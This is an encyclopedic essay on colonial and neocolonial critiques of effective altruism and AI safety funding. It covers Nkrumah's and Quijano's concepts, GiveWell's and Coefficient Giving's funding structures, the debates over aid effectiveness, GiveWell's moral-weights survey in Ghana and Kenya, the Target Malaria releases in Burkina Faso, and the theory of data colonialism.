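# Colonial and neocolonial critiques of effective altruism and AI safety funding

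## What critics mean by colonial and neocolonial, and whom they accuse

Colonial and neocolonial critiques of effective altruism argue that the movement, and the AI safety work it funds, repeat old relations of rule and dependence between rich countries and their former colonies. Effective altruism (EA) uses evidence and estimates of cost-effectiveness to decide how to do the most good with money or careers. AI safety is work to prevent harm from artificial intelligence, though the term often refers only to severe harm from very capable systems. Critics object that a few rich donors, most of them American, decide what gets funded. They also object that the Global South, meaning the poorer and mostly formerly colonised countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania, supplies labour and data but gets little of the benefit. The vocabulary of these critiques is older than EA, and much of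 it comes from Kwame Nkrumah and Aníbal Quijano.

### Colonialism, neocolonialism and coloniality

Colonialism is rule by one people over another that takes away the ruled people's sovereignty, and usually their land, labour or resources. No EA body governs a territory, so the literal charge is false. Most of the argument depends on two words derived from "colonialism".

Neocolonialism is outside control of a formally independent country through money, institutions or influence. The best-known account is Nkrumah (1965), *Neo-Colonialism, the Last Stage of Imperialism*, written while Nkrumah was president of Ghana, which he had led to independence. It describes a state with all the outward signs of sovereignty whose economy, and through it whose politics, is "directed from outside". In extreme cases this may involve troops, but the control is more often financial. A foreign power pays part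 of the cost of running the state, places civil servants where they can dictate policy, or controls the banks and the foreign exchange. The controlling party need not be the former ruler. Nkrumah wrote that the United States had taken over from France in South Vietnam, and he saw the Congo as controlled by financial concerns that belonged to no particular state. Because of the Congo case, later critics can apply the word to private foundations.

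Nkrumah wanted foreign investment in Ghana, provided it followed its government's plan, and he granted that investors might earn more there than in a neocolonial state. He wrote that "the question is one of power", so on his account whether investment is neocolonial depends on who sets the terms, not on how much the investors earn.

Nkrumah was harsher about aid. He called aid to a neocolonial state "merely a revolving credit", which the donor paid out and got back as higher profits. In his chapter *The mechanisms of neo-colonialism*, he compares aid, which averaged $6,000 million a year between 1960 and 1962, with what donors took out of the aided countries in 1961. He put the latter at $11,800 million: $5,000 million in profits, $1,000 million in interest and $5,800 million in "non-equivalent exchange", meaning trade at prices that underpay the poorer side. Profits and interest together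 only equal the aid, so the net loss depends entirely on the figure for unequal trade, which in turn depends on what fair prices would have been. In support, Nkrumah could point to price changes between 1951 and 1961, when primary products other than oil fell by 33.1 per cent and manufactured goods rose by 3.5 per cent.

Nkrumah's objection to the conditions attached to aid does not depend on his figures. Donors could require recipients to lower trade barriers, give them a say in public finances, and spend most of the money on the donors' own goods. He wavered on aid through international bodies. The book's introduction calls it "the only effective form of aid", while the later chapter calls it a trap, because American capital backed the World Bank and its sister agencies and borrowers had to submit their plans for review. He also accepted that many failed aid programmes were "well intentioned",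 so a donor's good motives do not answer his criticism.

Coloniality, a concept from the Peruvian sociologist Quijano, is the set of hierarchies of race, labour and knowledge that colonial rule created and that outlast it. Quijano (2007) argued in *Coloniality and Modernity/Rationality* that colonialism as a formal political order had mostly ended, but that coloniality was "still the most general form of domination in the world today". By the "coloniality of power" he meant that European conquerors sorted the world's people into ranked races, treated the ranking as a fact of nature, and assigned wage labour, serfdom and slavery by race.

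Much of Quijano's account concerns knowledge. The colonisers took what the colonised knew about mining, agriculture and engineering, suppressed their ways of producing knowledge, and later taught European ways selectively, to draw some of the colonised into the institutions of power. Europeans treated only themselves as knowing subjects and everyone else as objects to study or govern. Quijano called the result "a provincialism" posing as universalism. He still hoped that exchange between cultures would yield a rationality with a better claim to being universal. An effective altruist could share that hope and still dispute that cost-effectiveness estimates are provincial.

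Neocolonialism, in Nkrumah's theory, requires somebody abroad who is giving direction now. Quijano's theory of coloniality does not, since a hierarchy can persist through habits of hiring, training and citation that nobody intends as domination. Coloniality is therefore easier to allege than neocolonialism and much harder to refute.

### Four claims inside one word

In disputes over EA and AI, "colonial" usually combines four charges: extraction, outside control, exclusion of local knowledge, and a doctrine that justifies all three. Each can be true even if the others are false. Critics and defenders often confuse these charges with two milder complaints, inequality (some people have far more than others) and paternalism (somebody overrides people's choices for their own good).

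Extraction means value leaves a poorer country for a richer one, on terms the poorer side had no real power to bargain over. To show extraction, a critic has to count the flows in both directions, as Nkrumah tried to do, and explain why the losers could not get better terms. An income gap is not enough evidence, because two countries can differ in wealth without having any dealings. A donor who gives away mosquito nets is not extracting anything, even if the donor is overbearing. Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias extend this claim to the mass appropriation of human life as data in their theory of data colonialism.

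The claim of outside control is true where people abroad make decisions that a country's government or residents cannot refuse or change without intolerable consequences. The practical test is what happens to a country that refuses. A billionaire who chooses which charities to support has more influence than other people, but this inequality does not by itself amount to control of a country. Paternalism is closer to outside control but still distinct from it, because a government can be paternalistic towards its own citizens, and outsiders can control a country without trying to benefit anyone.

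Local knowledge is excluded when the people who will live with a decision know something relevant to it, but the procedure gives that knowledge no chance to count because of who holds it. A grant committee's lack of African members is a reason to suspect such exclusion, but proving it would require identifying a particular judgement that the committee ignored and that should have changed the outcome. This exclusion harms people's standing as knowers, which a fairer division of money would not repair. It differs from paternalism because a paternalist may listen carefully to people before overruling them.

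Quijano supplies the historical model for a colonial doctrine. In his account, Europeans saw history as a single line from the savage to the rational, with themselves at the front, so subordinating others could pass for helping them advance. A critic who finds such a doctrine in EA has to show that it implies subordination, or that decision-makers relied on it. Inequality can persist without any doctrine. Paternalism appeals to the welfare of the person it overrules, whereas a colonial doctrine can appeal to something larger, such as civilisation. Critics say that longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority or the chief one, appeals to future humanity in this way.

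### How effective altruists rank causes

EA is a little over fifteen years old. Its best-known advocates are the philosophers Peter Singer, William MacAskill and Toby Ord. According to *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025), EA's members are typically young, white, male, highly educated and resident in the United States or Britain. Unlike older philanthropy, EA compares whole causes before it compares charities.

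Effective altruism judges causes by three criteria, as defined by Coefficient Giving (2025), the movement's largest funder. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply. Neglectedness is how little philanthropic money the cause already attracts. Tractability is how much further progress such money could bring. Lead poisoning scores well on all three. About a million deaths a year are attributable to it, yet until 2024 philanthropists spent only $10–15 million a year on it. In Bangladesh, blood lead levels fell by roughly 30 per cent after the food safety authority acted on contaminated turmeric. Neglectedness matters because effective altruists care about what the next dollar achieves, and an extra dollar usually achieves more in a field that has little funding.

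Coefficient Giving came to fund AI safety by the same reasoning. If advanced AI carries an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's potential, then the problem is immensely important. Hardly anyone else was funding the field when Coefficient Giving began to in 2015. The numerical case is much weaker than it is for lead, because a reduction in the probability of catastrophe is hard to measure. For goals like this, Coefficient Giving relies on intermediate goals and qualitative comparisons, so more depends on the judgement of its staff.

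None of the three criteria covers who makes the estimates, and Taillandier and colleagues describe a case where that mattered. Specialists had coined the label "neglected tropical diseases" to win attention for illnesses overshadowed by HIV/AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. In a 2015 analysis, Max Dalton, who had no background in the field and later directed the Centre for Effective Altruism, put those three diseases back among the neglected ones because they too lacked money relative to other illnesses. One effective altruist the researchers interviewed wondered how far "a smart but non-expert person" could get by reading. The episode shows outsiders setting aside experts' categories, but it is weaker evidence of exclusion in Quijano's sense, because Dalton overrode scientists, campaigners and policymakers rather than patients.

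### Who pays and who decides

Two organisations handle most of the money. GiveWell, founded by the former hedge-fund managers Elie Hassenfeld and Holden Karnofsky, evaluates and funds programmes in global health and poverty. According to its *Metrics Report 2025*, it raised $616 million in the year to January 2026, 84 per cent from individuals and family foundations and 16 per cent from Coefficient Giving. More than 35,000 people gave, but 39 donors of $1 million or more supplied about $360 million of the $496 million that passed through GiveWell itself. Donors let GiveWell decide how to allocate around 95 per cent of all the funds, and its research staff make most of those decisions. According to GiveWell, its board has approved individual grants from GiveWell-held funds only in rare circumstances since October 2022. In February 2026 it gave the leaders of its research subteams more authority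 over grants below $1 million (GiveWell 2026).

Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. For most of its history it worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures" (Coefficient Giving, *The story behind our new name*). Other donors now provide about a fifth of the money it directs, based on figures in *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger 2026). Tuna chairs the four-person board of the company that employs its grantmakers, and the other members are Moskovitz, Hassenfeld and the chief executive, Alexander Berger (Coefficient Giving, *Our Structure*).

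Below the board, programme officers propose grants and senior staff approve them. Helen Toner, then on the staff, described the rule in 2017. Senior staff should be persuaded of the case for at least half of an officer's grants and able to imagine being persuaded of another 40 per cent, and the officer could make the last 10 per cent at their discretion. The process may well have changed since. In *Our Grantmaking So Far*, Toner defended keeping the number of decision-makers "as small as possible", so that grants could rest on deep knowledge of a field instead of on evidence that a larger group could easily verify. Both critics of outside control and defenders of good grantmaking can cite that passage.

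The other two bodies recruit and organise people. The Centre for Effective Altruism supports the movement's community. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of about $3.4 million to it in November 2023, according to an entry reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Centre for Effective Altruism*. 80,000 Hours advises people on careers that do good. Its *Our donors* page shows that the organisation had received about £45 million by January 2026, including more than £20 million from Coefficient Giving, its largest donor.

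The same few names recur. Tuna also sits on GiveWell's board, although GiveWell (2017) stresses that it is separate from Coefficient Giving and that it caps support from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures at 20 per cent of its operating costs. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its near-term commitment to GiveWell's grants to $1 billion (GiveWell, *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment*, 2026). A post on the movement's own forum, *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell USD1 billion*, complained that this made the concentration of power worse, if anything.

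Funding is therefore clearly concentrated among a few donors, but it is harder to show that they control countries. GiveWell directed $427 million in its 2025 reporting year to programmes in 32 countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America. That averages at most about $13 million a country, far too little to steer an economy in the way Nkrumah described, though a single grant of $62.6 million for nets in four Nigerian states can matter a great deal to a malaria programme. Some grants depend on the charity first signing an agreement with local government, which gives officials a way to refuse. However, GiveWell responded to the 2025 foreign aid cuts partly by paying for advisers to governments, and Nkrumah counted outside officials among the instruments of neocolonialism where they could dictate policy. It is unclear whether a health minister could in practice ignore such an adviser, or turn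 down nets that nobody else will buy.

### Companies, researchers and donors

Critics often group AI companies, AI safety researchers and EA donors together, but the four claims apply to them differently. The charge of extraction is mainly against the companies, which build and sell the models, collect the data and buy data work (paid human labelling, rating and filtering of the material that trains and moderates AI systems). Coefficient Giving comes close to making part of this charge. It writes that the rewards of advancing AI go to the leading companies while the risks are "imposed on others", and gives this as a reason for donors to fund safety work.

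AI safety researchers work in universities, non-profits and AI companies, and mostly study how AI systems fail and how to prevent it. The charges of exclusion and doctrine could fit them, because their view of the danger helps determine which harms get attention. EA donors choose the causes and fund them, which exposes them to the charge of outside control. That charge could be true even of a donor who has taken nothing from anyone.

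The groups do overlap. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, pledged to give away 10 per cent of his income, and that other prospective donors have supported GiveWell for years or already work with Coefficient Giving. Donors are now giving from fortunes held in AI company shares, and evidence about how a company made its money bears on those gifts as well. But a critic has to show the connection in each case. For example, a university researcher on a grant from Coefficient Giving has no say in what a contractor in Nairobi pays its data labellers.

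## From 2009: objections to effective altruism's work on poverty

Most objections to EA's work on poverty began as objections to government aid. In 2009 the Zambian economist Dambisa Moyo argued in *Dead Aid* that decades of Western money had fed corruption in African states, weakened their institutions and made them dependent on donors. She wanted donors to phase out the money over about five years and replace it with bonds, trade and foreign investment. Her critique excluded emergency relief and charities, so most of it does not apply to the programmes GiveWell recommends. But one of her examples concerns free mosquito nets, which later became one of effective altruists' favourite purchases. She imagined an African net maker with ten employees who goes out of business when a foreign donor ships in 100,000 free nets. Within a few years the nets have torn and nobody nearby makes new ones.

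In *The White Man's Burden* (2006), William Easterly, a former World Bank economist, contrasted "planners", who set goals from far away and seldom learn whether they have failed, with "searchers", who find out what people want and answer for the results. By his count, the West had spent $2.3 trillion on aid over fifty years and still had not got twelve-cent malaria medicines to children who needed them. GiveWell can claim to have met part of that complaint, since it checks whether the medicine arrives and works. But it reports to donors, whereas Easterly wanted aid agencies to answer to the poor.

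Angus Deaton, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2015, argued in *The Great Escape* (2013) that governments funded by taxes have to bargain with their citizens, and that aid leads them to bargain with foreigners instead. In 2015 *Boston Review* published Peter Singer's defence of EA with replies from Deaton and others, and the old argument about aid became an argument about EA. Deaton's reply said that development is "neither a financial nor a technical problem but a political problem". He and later critics accused EA of treating the symptoms of poverty rather than its causes, of weakening poor states, and of not listening to poor people. Of the four claims covered by the word "colonial", the accusation about listening is closest to exclusion of local knowledge, and all three accusations relate to outside control.

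### Symptoms and causes

"Lack of money is not killing people," Deaton wrote. He blamed disorganised and underfunded health systems, governments that cared little about those systems, and people's well-founded distrust of both their governments and foreigners. A donor can pay for pills without changing any of this. The political theorist Cecelia Lynch argued that EA leaves the aid industry's "neocolonial and paternalistic practices" in place and may entrench them by giving them a more technical vocabulary. An aid worker who writes as Carneades accused EA's charities of guaranteeing that communities will always need aid by doing work the communities could do for themselves.

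Other critics trace poverty to world trade. Jason Hickel and colleagues estimated in 2022 that rich countries had drawn labour and materials worth $10.8 trillion from the Global South in 2015 alone, and that the drain since 1990 was about thirty times the aid the South had received. The estimate values Southern labour and materials at Northern prices, so it depends on an assumption about fair prices, as Nkrumah's figure for unequal trade did. Even if the estimate is right, bed-net charities did not set those prices, so the remaining charge is that EA draws money and attention away from changing them. Fifteen economists, including Deaton, James Heckman and Joseph Stiglitz, made a version of this charge in *The Guardian* in 2018, when they attacked "the 'aid effectiveness' craze" for ignoring root causes.

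Singer replied in The Japan Times (2018) that donors will probably achieve more by meeting the needs of particular people than by trying to end poverty at its roots. This could be true even if Deaton is right about how countries become rich, because it is a claim about what private donors can achieve. In *Doing Good Better* (2015), William MacAskill used Easterly's total of $2.3 trillion to defend aid. Even if that money had achieved nothing except the eradication of smallpox, which prevented at least 60 million deaths, aid would have cost less than $40,000 per life saved, far below what rich governments will spend to save one of their own citizens. However, smallpox is the easiest case for defending aid, and Deaton accepts it. In his reply in *Boston Review*, Singer quoted *The Great Escape* as calling the case for aid against diseases such as HIV/AIDS and smallpox "strong".

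Singer had more trouble with political reform. He conceded that randomised trials cannot assess it, but thought effective altruists could still support it. Kuhn, in *The Slippery Utilitarian*, called his answer a rhetorical move. If "effective altruism" means doing whatever works best, then what effective altruists fund cannot count against it. It is fairer to judge the movement by its spending. In 2020 Hauke Hillebrandt and John Halstead, both from inside the movement, argued that its usual poverty programmes do little for economic growth. Their essay won a prize on the movement's forum, so effective altruists do listen to this objection, but GiveWell (2025) still funds few programmes that aim mainly to raise incomes.

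In *Is Effective Altruism Anti-political?*, Freiman (2025) argues that the usual political criticisms of EA are mistaken, starting with the charge that it neglects root causes. He has a good case on that charge, because treating a symptom is a mistake only if it delays a cure or if the same money would have bought one, and critics have rarely shown either. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, argues that relief can itself address causes, because people who receive help become "more empowered to contribute to society". A child who survives malaria can go to school, and a family with some cash can start a business. Karnofsky thinks these indirect gains might exceed the ones GiveWell measures. They are about as hard to measure as the political damage Deaton fears, so effective altruists who count the gains should take the damage seriously too.

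The anthropologist China Scherz questions the ideal of self-sufficiency behind Carneades's complaint. During fieldwork with Ugandan nonprofits, Scherz found that many people preferred programmes that gave them food, medicine or money to ones that promised to build their "capacity". A critic who tells them to prefer self-sufficiency is also an outsider deciding what is good for them, although their preference may only reflect never having encountered a good capacity-building programme.

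### Weakening the state

Clough (2015), in *Effective altruism's political blind spot*, worried that charities can weaken the state services they work beside. In her argument, a charity opens a better school or clinic where the government already runs one, and some families switch to it. These tend to be the families most able to complain, so officials face less pressure and scale the public service back or let it decline. The poorest families, for whom the charity has no room, then have a worse service than before the charity came.

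Randomised controlled trials, the kind of evidence EA favours, can miss this harm. A trial assigns a programme at random and compares the people who get it with those who do not. It measures the gains of the charity's users but not the losses of people outside the trial. If the charity weakens a public clinic that the comparison group depends on, the gap between the groups widens, and the charity can look more effective because of the harm it has done. Clough wanted donors to consider a broader range of evidence and to support advocacy groups that hold states to account.

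Daron Acemoglu, an economist who also replied to Singer in *Boston Review*, feared that people would find it harder to trust the state once outsiders had taken over the services they expect from it. The philosopher Jeff McMahan added that foreign aid may help dictators resist pressure for change. Wood (2023), in *Is it morally wrong to donate to NGOs?*, describes how another philosopher, Larry Temkin, once championed giving to aid organisations but now opposes it in the poorest and most aid-dependent countries, though he still supports it in some other places. Temkin fears that foreign organisations hire skilled people away from public services, shift national priorities towards foreign interests and make governments less responsive to their citizens.

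MacAskill replied that Temkin admits to offering no empirical evidence for these concerns. He also said that Temkin relies almost entirely on one chapter of Deaton's book and passes over a vast literature in development economics. This is a fair criticism of Temkin's method, but good evidence has since emerged for one of his fears.

*The Unintended Consequences of NGO-Provided Aid on Government Services in Uganda* follows a large foreign organisation as it began to offer basic health services in rural villages. In half of the villages that already had a government health worker, the organisation hired that worker. Health care in those villages got worse and infant mortality rose. Where it hired somebody else, health improved. Health also improved in villages that had no government health worker, but more schools closed there and attendance fell, because schools draw on the same few skilled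 people. In the published version (2025), the researchers conclude that the organisation's arrival reduced the total supply of health services in places with government health workers. They attribute this to the organisation offering better pay and more chance to earn from sales.

In Uganda, a permanent village health service caused harm through its hiring, which supports Temkin's mechanism more directly than Clough's. A campaign that hands out nets every few years competes much less for staff, so the Ugandan result is not a good basis for judging GiveWell's main programmes. It does show that a charity can raise infant mortality while offering the kind of care that saves infants. Funders can address this problem fairly cheaply by refusing to pay for the recruitment of serving government health workers and having their evaluators measure the effects on nearby public services.

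### Who gets heard

Deaton asked why the world's poor had "such a passive role" in Singer's account of giving, and cited polls in which Africans had different priorities from Singer's. The political philosopher Monique Deveaux objects to Singer's best-known example, in which a passer-by must wade into a pond to save a drowning child. Aid can damage labour markets and local institutions, which the pond rescue does not put at risk. Deveaux warns that aid can also undermine poor people's own movements by diverting resources and "short-circuiting community-led development processes".

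The political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein was friendlier to EA. Opalo's *On effective altruism* quotes a long passage in which she called it "far superior to charity appeals based on identifiable victims", because it asks donors to look at effects. But she expected the cheap health measures to run out. She thought deeper change would require working with local activists, and that the movement Singer described did not cultivate the attitudes or relationships for this. She proposed a database of effective social movements to help donors find organisations in the Global South that were already fighting for equality.

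Anthony Kalulu, a Ugandan farmer and activist, objects on more practical grounds that EA is worse than traditional philanthropy at including the very poor. In his experience, even the Gates Foundation occasionally supports a small grassroots project, whereas EA never does. One man's experience cannot establish a pattern, but the barrier he describes is plausible. GiveWell wants enough research behind a programme to estimate what it achieves per dollar, and a village group can seldom pay for such research.

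Matthew Doran, who had just finished a geography degree at Oxford, gave the most theoretical version of the complaint in 2022. He argued that effective altruists accept only certain kinds of evidence, mainly numbers, peer-reviewed papers and randomised trials. People without access to universities have to translate what they know into those terms, and some of it is lost. Doran's example is a rainforest that its inhabitants regard as ancestral land. An analyst who asks what the forest is worth has already treated it as something with a price. Doran concluded that EA's top choices are best only "according to the priorities and epistemology of its gatekeepers". Drawing on Quijano, he called the result epistemic violence. He also accepted that recipients might agree with EA's choices, and said he would keep consulting its advice on giving. His argument shows that effective altruists cannot be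 sure of that agreement, which is a good reason to ask recipients.

Defenders can point to Suvita, a charity in India that grew out of an EA incubator. It recruits well-connected villagers to spread news of vaccinations and texts reminders to parents. Varsha Venugopal, a co-founder, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that growing up in India had helped her understand local politics, though she added that her middle-class upbringing might not reflect the lives of people in other regions or on other incomes.

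Unconditional cash transfers are a more direct reply, which Singer used in 2015. GiveDirectly, a charity that many effective altruists have supported, sends money to poor households and lets them spend it as they like. For the programmes that use it, cash answers the objection almost completely. But GiveWell has mostly used cash as a benchmark for other programmes, and in 2019 a charity had to look two to three times as cost-effective as cash to meet its threshold. Whether a malaria programme meets it depends partly on how much extra income is judged to be worth as much as a life, a number GiveWell's staff supplied themselves until 2019.

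### What people in Ghana and Kenya told GiveWell

GiveWell calls these numbers moral weights and expresses each as a multiple of the value of doubling one person's consumption for one year. Staff members each proposed a set of weights, and GiveWell took the median. GiveWell knew of no earlier study that had asked people in sub-Saharan Africa how they would trade money against the risk of death, so in March 2019 it paid the research organisation IDinsight to carry one out. GiveWell's *IDinsight — Beneficiary preferences survey (2019)* (2019) puts the grant at $474,374.

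Between May and September 2019, IDinsight interviewed about 1,820 people in extreme poverty, who lived on an average of $297 a year. GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019) describes the two main methods. In one, interviewers asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 20 in every 1,000 people over ten years, and a medicine that would cut this to 15. They then asked how much the person would pay for the medicine, in instalments. The average was about $204 for a child under five and $169 for anyone older. The medicine would save one life for every 200 people, so multiplying these averages by 200 gives the value of one life, which was $40,763 for a child under five and $33,798 for someone older.

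The other method asked respondents to choose between two programmes on behalf of their community. One might save six young children and give $1,000 each to five families, while the other saved five children and gave the same amount to each of ten families. Interviewers kept raising the number of payments to see when people would switch to the programme with more cash. About 54 per cent switched at some point and 8 per cent always chose the programme with more cash. The remaining 38 per cent always chose to save the extra life, even against $10 million in transfers. This method implied values of $91,049 for a child under five and $47,644 for an older person.

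IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences* reports central estimates of $65,906 for the life of a child under five and $40,721 for the life of someone aged five or over, each the average of the two methods. The first is 4.9 times the GiveWell staff median for that group, and the second is 1.7 times. Respondents valued a young child's life at about 1.6 times that of someone aged five or over, whereas staff had valued it at little more than half.

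| Source of the weights | Preventing a death under five | Preventing a death at five or over |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell staff median, August 2019 | 47 | 85 |
| Survey, willingness to pay | 143 | 118 |
| Survey, choice between programmes | 318 | 167 |
| GiveWell, November 2019 | 100 | 100 |
| GiveWell, 2020 (malaria deaths) | 117 | 83 |
| GiveWell, 2021 update (malaria deaths) | 116 | 73 |

The direction of the survey's results is much more reliable than their size. Only 34 per cent of respondents could say at first that a risk of 1 in 100 is larger than 2 in 1,000, although most could after an explanation. IDinsight based the willingness-to-pay results on the 62 per cent who passed a set of easier questions. In an earlier field test, people offered only about twice as much for a medicine thirty times as effective, so a different choice of risk would have produced very different values for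 a life. The choice experiment was even less reliable. Its central estimate was $200,877 in Ghana and $14,499 in Kenya, with standard errors several times larger. People may also have felt that choosing cash over a child would sound callous.

In November 2019 GiveWell raised both weights to 100, citing the survey and separate arguments for putting more weight on health. It reported that the change had no major effect on how it divided money among charities that year. GiveWell (2020) revised the weights again after asking about 70 of its largest donors to choose between preventing deaths at different ages. The donors' answers counted for 60 per cent of the new weights, one staff member's earlier figures for 10 per cent, and years of life lost, a common health measure, for 30 per cent. GiveWell used years of life lost partly as a stand-in for the survey, whose own results by age it found too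 erratic.

The 60/10/30 split concerns only the value of deaths at different ages. GiveWell kept the balance between saving lives and raising incomes that it had adopted after the survey, and its weight for a young child is still more than double the old staff figure. Some critics' conclusion that GiveWell threw the survey away is therefore unfair. They have a better case on older people, because by 2021 its weight for them had fallen to 73, further from the respondents' answers than the staff's 85 had been.

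IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power* suggests that this process might make GiveWell "among the world's most democratic private philanthropic foundations". IDinsight is not a neutral judge, since GiveWell funded it to run the surveys. The respondents did influence the result, but GiveWell chose the questions, decided which answers to believe and set the final weights. The people surveyed could not vote on these decisions or appeal them. GiveWell consulted them, which is more than most donors do, but it would have shared the decision only if some of their answers could bind it even when its staff disagreed.

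GiveWell's treatment of the people who refused to trade lives for cash comes close to what Doran described. It suspected that they were responding to social pressure or believed life was too sacred to price, and it judged such answers "not helpful for resource allocation". Yet a funder could act on those answers by putting saving lives first. When IDinsight asked recipients to choose programmes for their communities, many chose ones that give recipients less choice than cash does. Following the survey in full would have moved money from GiveDirectly to malaria charities, which is awkward for critics who see cash as the way to respect poor people's choices.

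In January 2025 GiveWell gave IDinsight another $299,083 to test better methods. GiveWell's *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots (2025)* says that ideally the people affected by its programmes would drive the weights. GiveWell describes its own current approach as not satisfactory. IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports that the results in Kenya were broadly similar to those of 2019. About a quarter of respondents said that no number of cash payments would persuade them to give up saving one more child. Nearly all refused to trade a young woman's access to family planning for cash. A fluke is now a less likely explanation for the refusals, though similar questions may invite similar biases.

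### Gene-drive research in Burkina Faso

Consultation is harder when nobody in a village can opt out, as with Target Malaria, a research consortium led from Imperial College London. It aims to suppress malaria mosquitoes with a gene drive, a genetic change that spreads through a wild population because nearly all of an insect's offspring inherit it, instead of the usual half. Open Philanthropy granted Target Malaria $17.5 million in 2017, and the Gates Foundation has been its main funder. In Burkina Faso, scientists at a national research institute ran the work.

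The team never released gene-drive mosquitoes there. In July 2019, with the approval of the national biosafety agency, it released about 6,400 genetically modified sterile males in the village of Bana. The team made the release to gather data and practise, and the insects could not spread their modification or reduce malaria. The ETC Group, the African Centre for Biodiversity and a coalition of Burkinabè organisations accused the project of using Africans as test subjects for a risky technology. They said it had not obtained free, prior and informed consent from everyone a release might affect.

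Target Malaria applied two standards of consent. It asked for individual consent from people who took a direct part, such as those who let researchers collect mosquitoes in their homes. For the release, it sought the agreement of the whole village through meetings and local representatives, and its staff worked with linguists on a Dioula glossary so that they could explain genetics in a local language. Requiring individual consent to a release would give every resident a veto, because the mosquitoes would also enter the homes of people who objected. Collective agreement avoids that, but it lets representatives commit neighbours who may disagree. One village's agreement would also be far too narrow for an actual gene drive, which could cross borders. And the villagers, like GiveWell's respondents, could only say yes or no to a plan that others had made.

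On 11 August 2025, again with regulatory approval, the team released a second strain without a gene drive, in the village of Souroukoudingan. Officials sealed the project's mosquito facilities a week later. On 22 August the military government ordered Target Malaria to stop all its activities in the country and announced that the remaining samples would be destroyed.

Burkina Faso ended a foreign-funded project within two weeks of a release, so the project's funders did not control the country, and the strict neocolonial charge fails here. The halt is much weaker evidence for the critics' claims about consent. Burkina Faso's rulers took power in a coup, and we cannot tell from their order what people in Bana or Souroukoudingan wanted, or what the families who lose children to malaria would have chosen.

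### Which objection has the best evidence

The complaint that EA does not listen has the strongest support, though the evidence supports a milder version than Kalulu's or Doran's. GiveWell's documents show that its staff had misjudged how poor people value a young child's life, and that it later gave donors more say than recipients over how to value deaths at different ages. Some effective altruists who have debated the neocolonial charge on the movement's forum concede this point but reject the claim that EA keeps people poor. They are right to reject it, since nobody has shown that nets or malaria pills prolong poverty.

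The evidence that charities can weaken states is narrower, but it concerns infant deaths, so a funder should probably act on it first. Emma Saunders-Hastings, a political theorist who also replied to Singer in 2015, thought EA's charities had mostly avoided a conflict between effectiveness and democratic accountability by sticking to simple health measures. She expected limits on donors' power to matter more as the movement grew. It has since grown a great deal, and more of its money now goes to AI.

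## 2018 to 2021: colonialism as an account of data and AI

While effective altruists and their critics argued about aid, a few scholars of media and computing were developing a colonial critique of the companies that collect data and build AI. Its best-known version is the theory of data colonialism, developed by Nick Couldry, a sociologist of media at the London School of Economics, and Ulises Mejias, who teaches communications at the State University of New York. Couldry and Mejias (2018) first published the theory in an article, *Data colonialism*, and expanded it a year later into a book, *The Costs of Connection*. They claim that companies are appropriating human life itself by arranging it so that they can continuously extract data from it for profit. Mejias (2019), in *Some thoughts on decolonizing data*, defended the word "colonialism" on the grounds that European colonialism served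 to dispossess people, and he thinks data collection now does the same.

### How daily life becomes a company's property

In *Preface for The Costs of Connection*, Couldry and Mejias use a shopping list to explain how something becomes data. A list typed into Google's Keep app is data in their sense, unlike one on a scrap of paper, because it enters a company's infrastructure and can earn the company money. A single list is worth almost nothing until it is combined with data about other lists, people and moments, so companies design apps, household devices and workplaces to keep people producing records. After several fainting spells, for example, the novelist Sally Rooney began using an app that reminded her to drink water, and even thirst became something a company could record. Couldry and Mejias call the resulting ties between people and institutions "data relations" and expect them to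 matter as much to capitalism as wage labour does.

Users also have to accept a platform's terms, which few people read. In *Colonized by Data*, a talk at Harvard, Couldry and Mejias (2019) compared such terms with the Requerimiento, a Spanish edict of 1513 used in the conquest of the Americas. An early version of the terms for Google's Chrome browser, since revised, gave the company a "perpetual, irrevocable, worldwide, royalty-free" licence to copy, adapt and publish whatever users posted through its services. Conquistadors read the Requerimiento aloud outside villages, in the middle of the night, to people who knew no Spanish. It demanded that the villagers submit to the Church and the Spanish crown. If they refused, the Spaniards would make war on them, seize their goods and enslave them along with their wives and children.

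Both texts make taking look authorised. The stronger party writes the terms alone, in language the other side cannot follow, and then acts as if it had permission. But a village that refused faced war, while someone who rejects Chrome's terms needs another browser. A user loses more by refusing a service that has no real rival. Couldry and Mejias give the example of YouTube, which is practically the only place to post a video for a wide public.

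Couldry and Mejias (2019) make a better argument in *Making data colonialism liveable*, which is that refusing consent would not protect people much because companies often judge a person by patterns in other people's records. For example, a hypothetical lender could turn down an applicant who had never used its app because people with a similar address and phone had failed to repay. This is why they call consent "beside the point". They welcomed the European Union's data protection law of 2018 as a symbolic challenge to the industry, but thought it did not address the main problem because it relied on consent and did not question continuous data collection.

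The company then has to establish that it owns the data it has gathered. Colonial powers treated land as *terra nullius*, nobody's land, if they recognised no owner, and claimed it by occupying it. Following the legal scholar Julie Cohen, Couldry and Mejias argue that the law now treats the traces people leave online as ownerless in the same way. They found the reasoning stated most openly by Carl Schmitt, a German legal theorist who approved of the European conquests. Schmitt did not claim that the conquests had been legal in the ordinary sense, but argued that "effective occupation", justified by the Europeans' superior science and maps, had created a new kind of title. On this comparison, companies take possession of data first and defend their right to it later. Arun (2025), in *‘Data Colonialism’ and the Political Economy of Big Tech*, adds that weak data protection law lets companies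 gather the data, and contract and trade secret law then lets them keep it to themselves.

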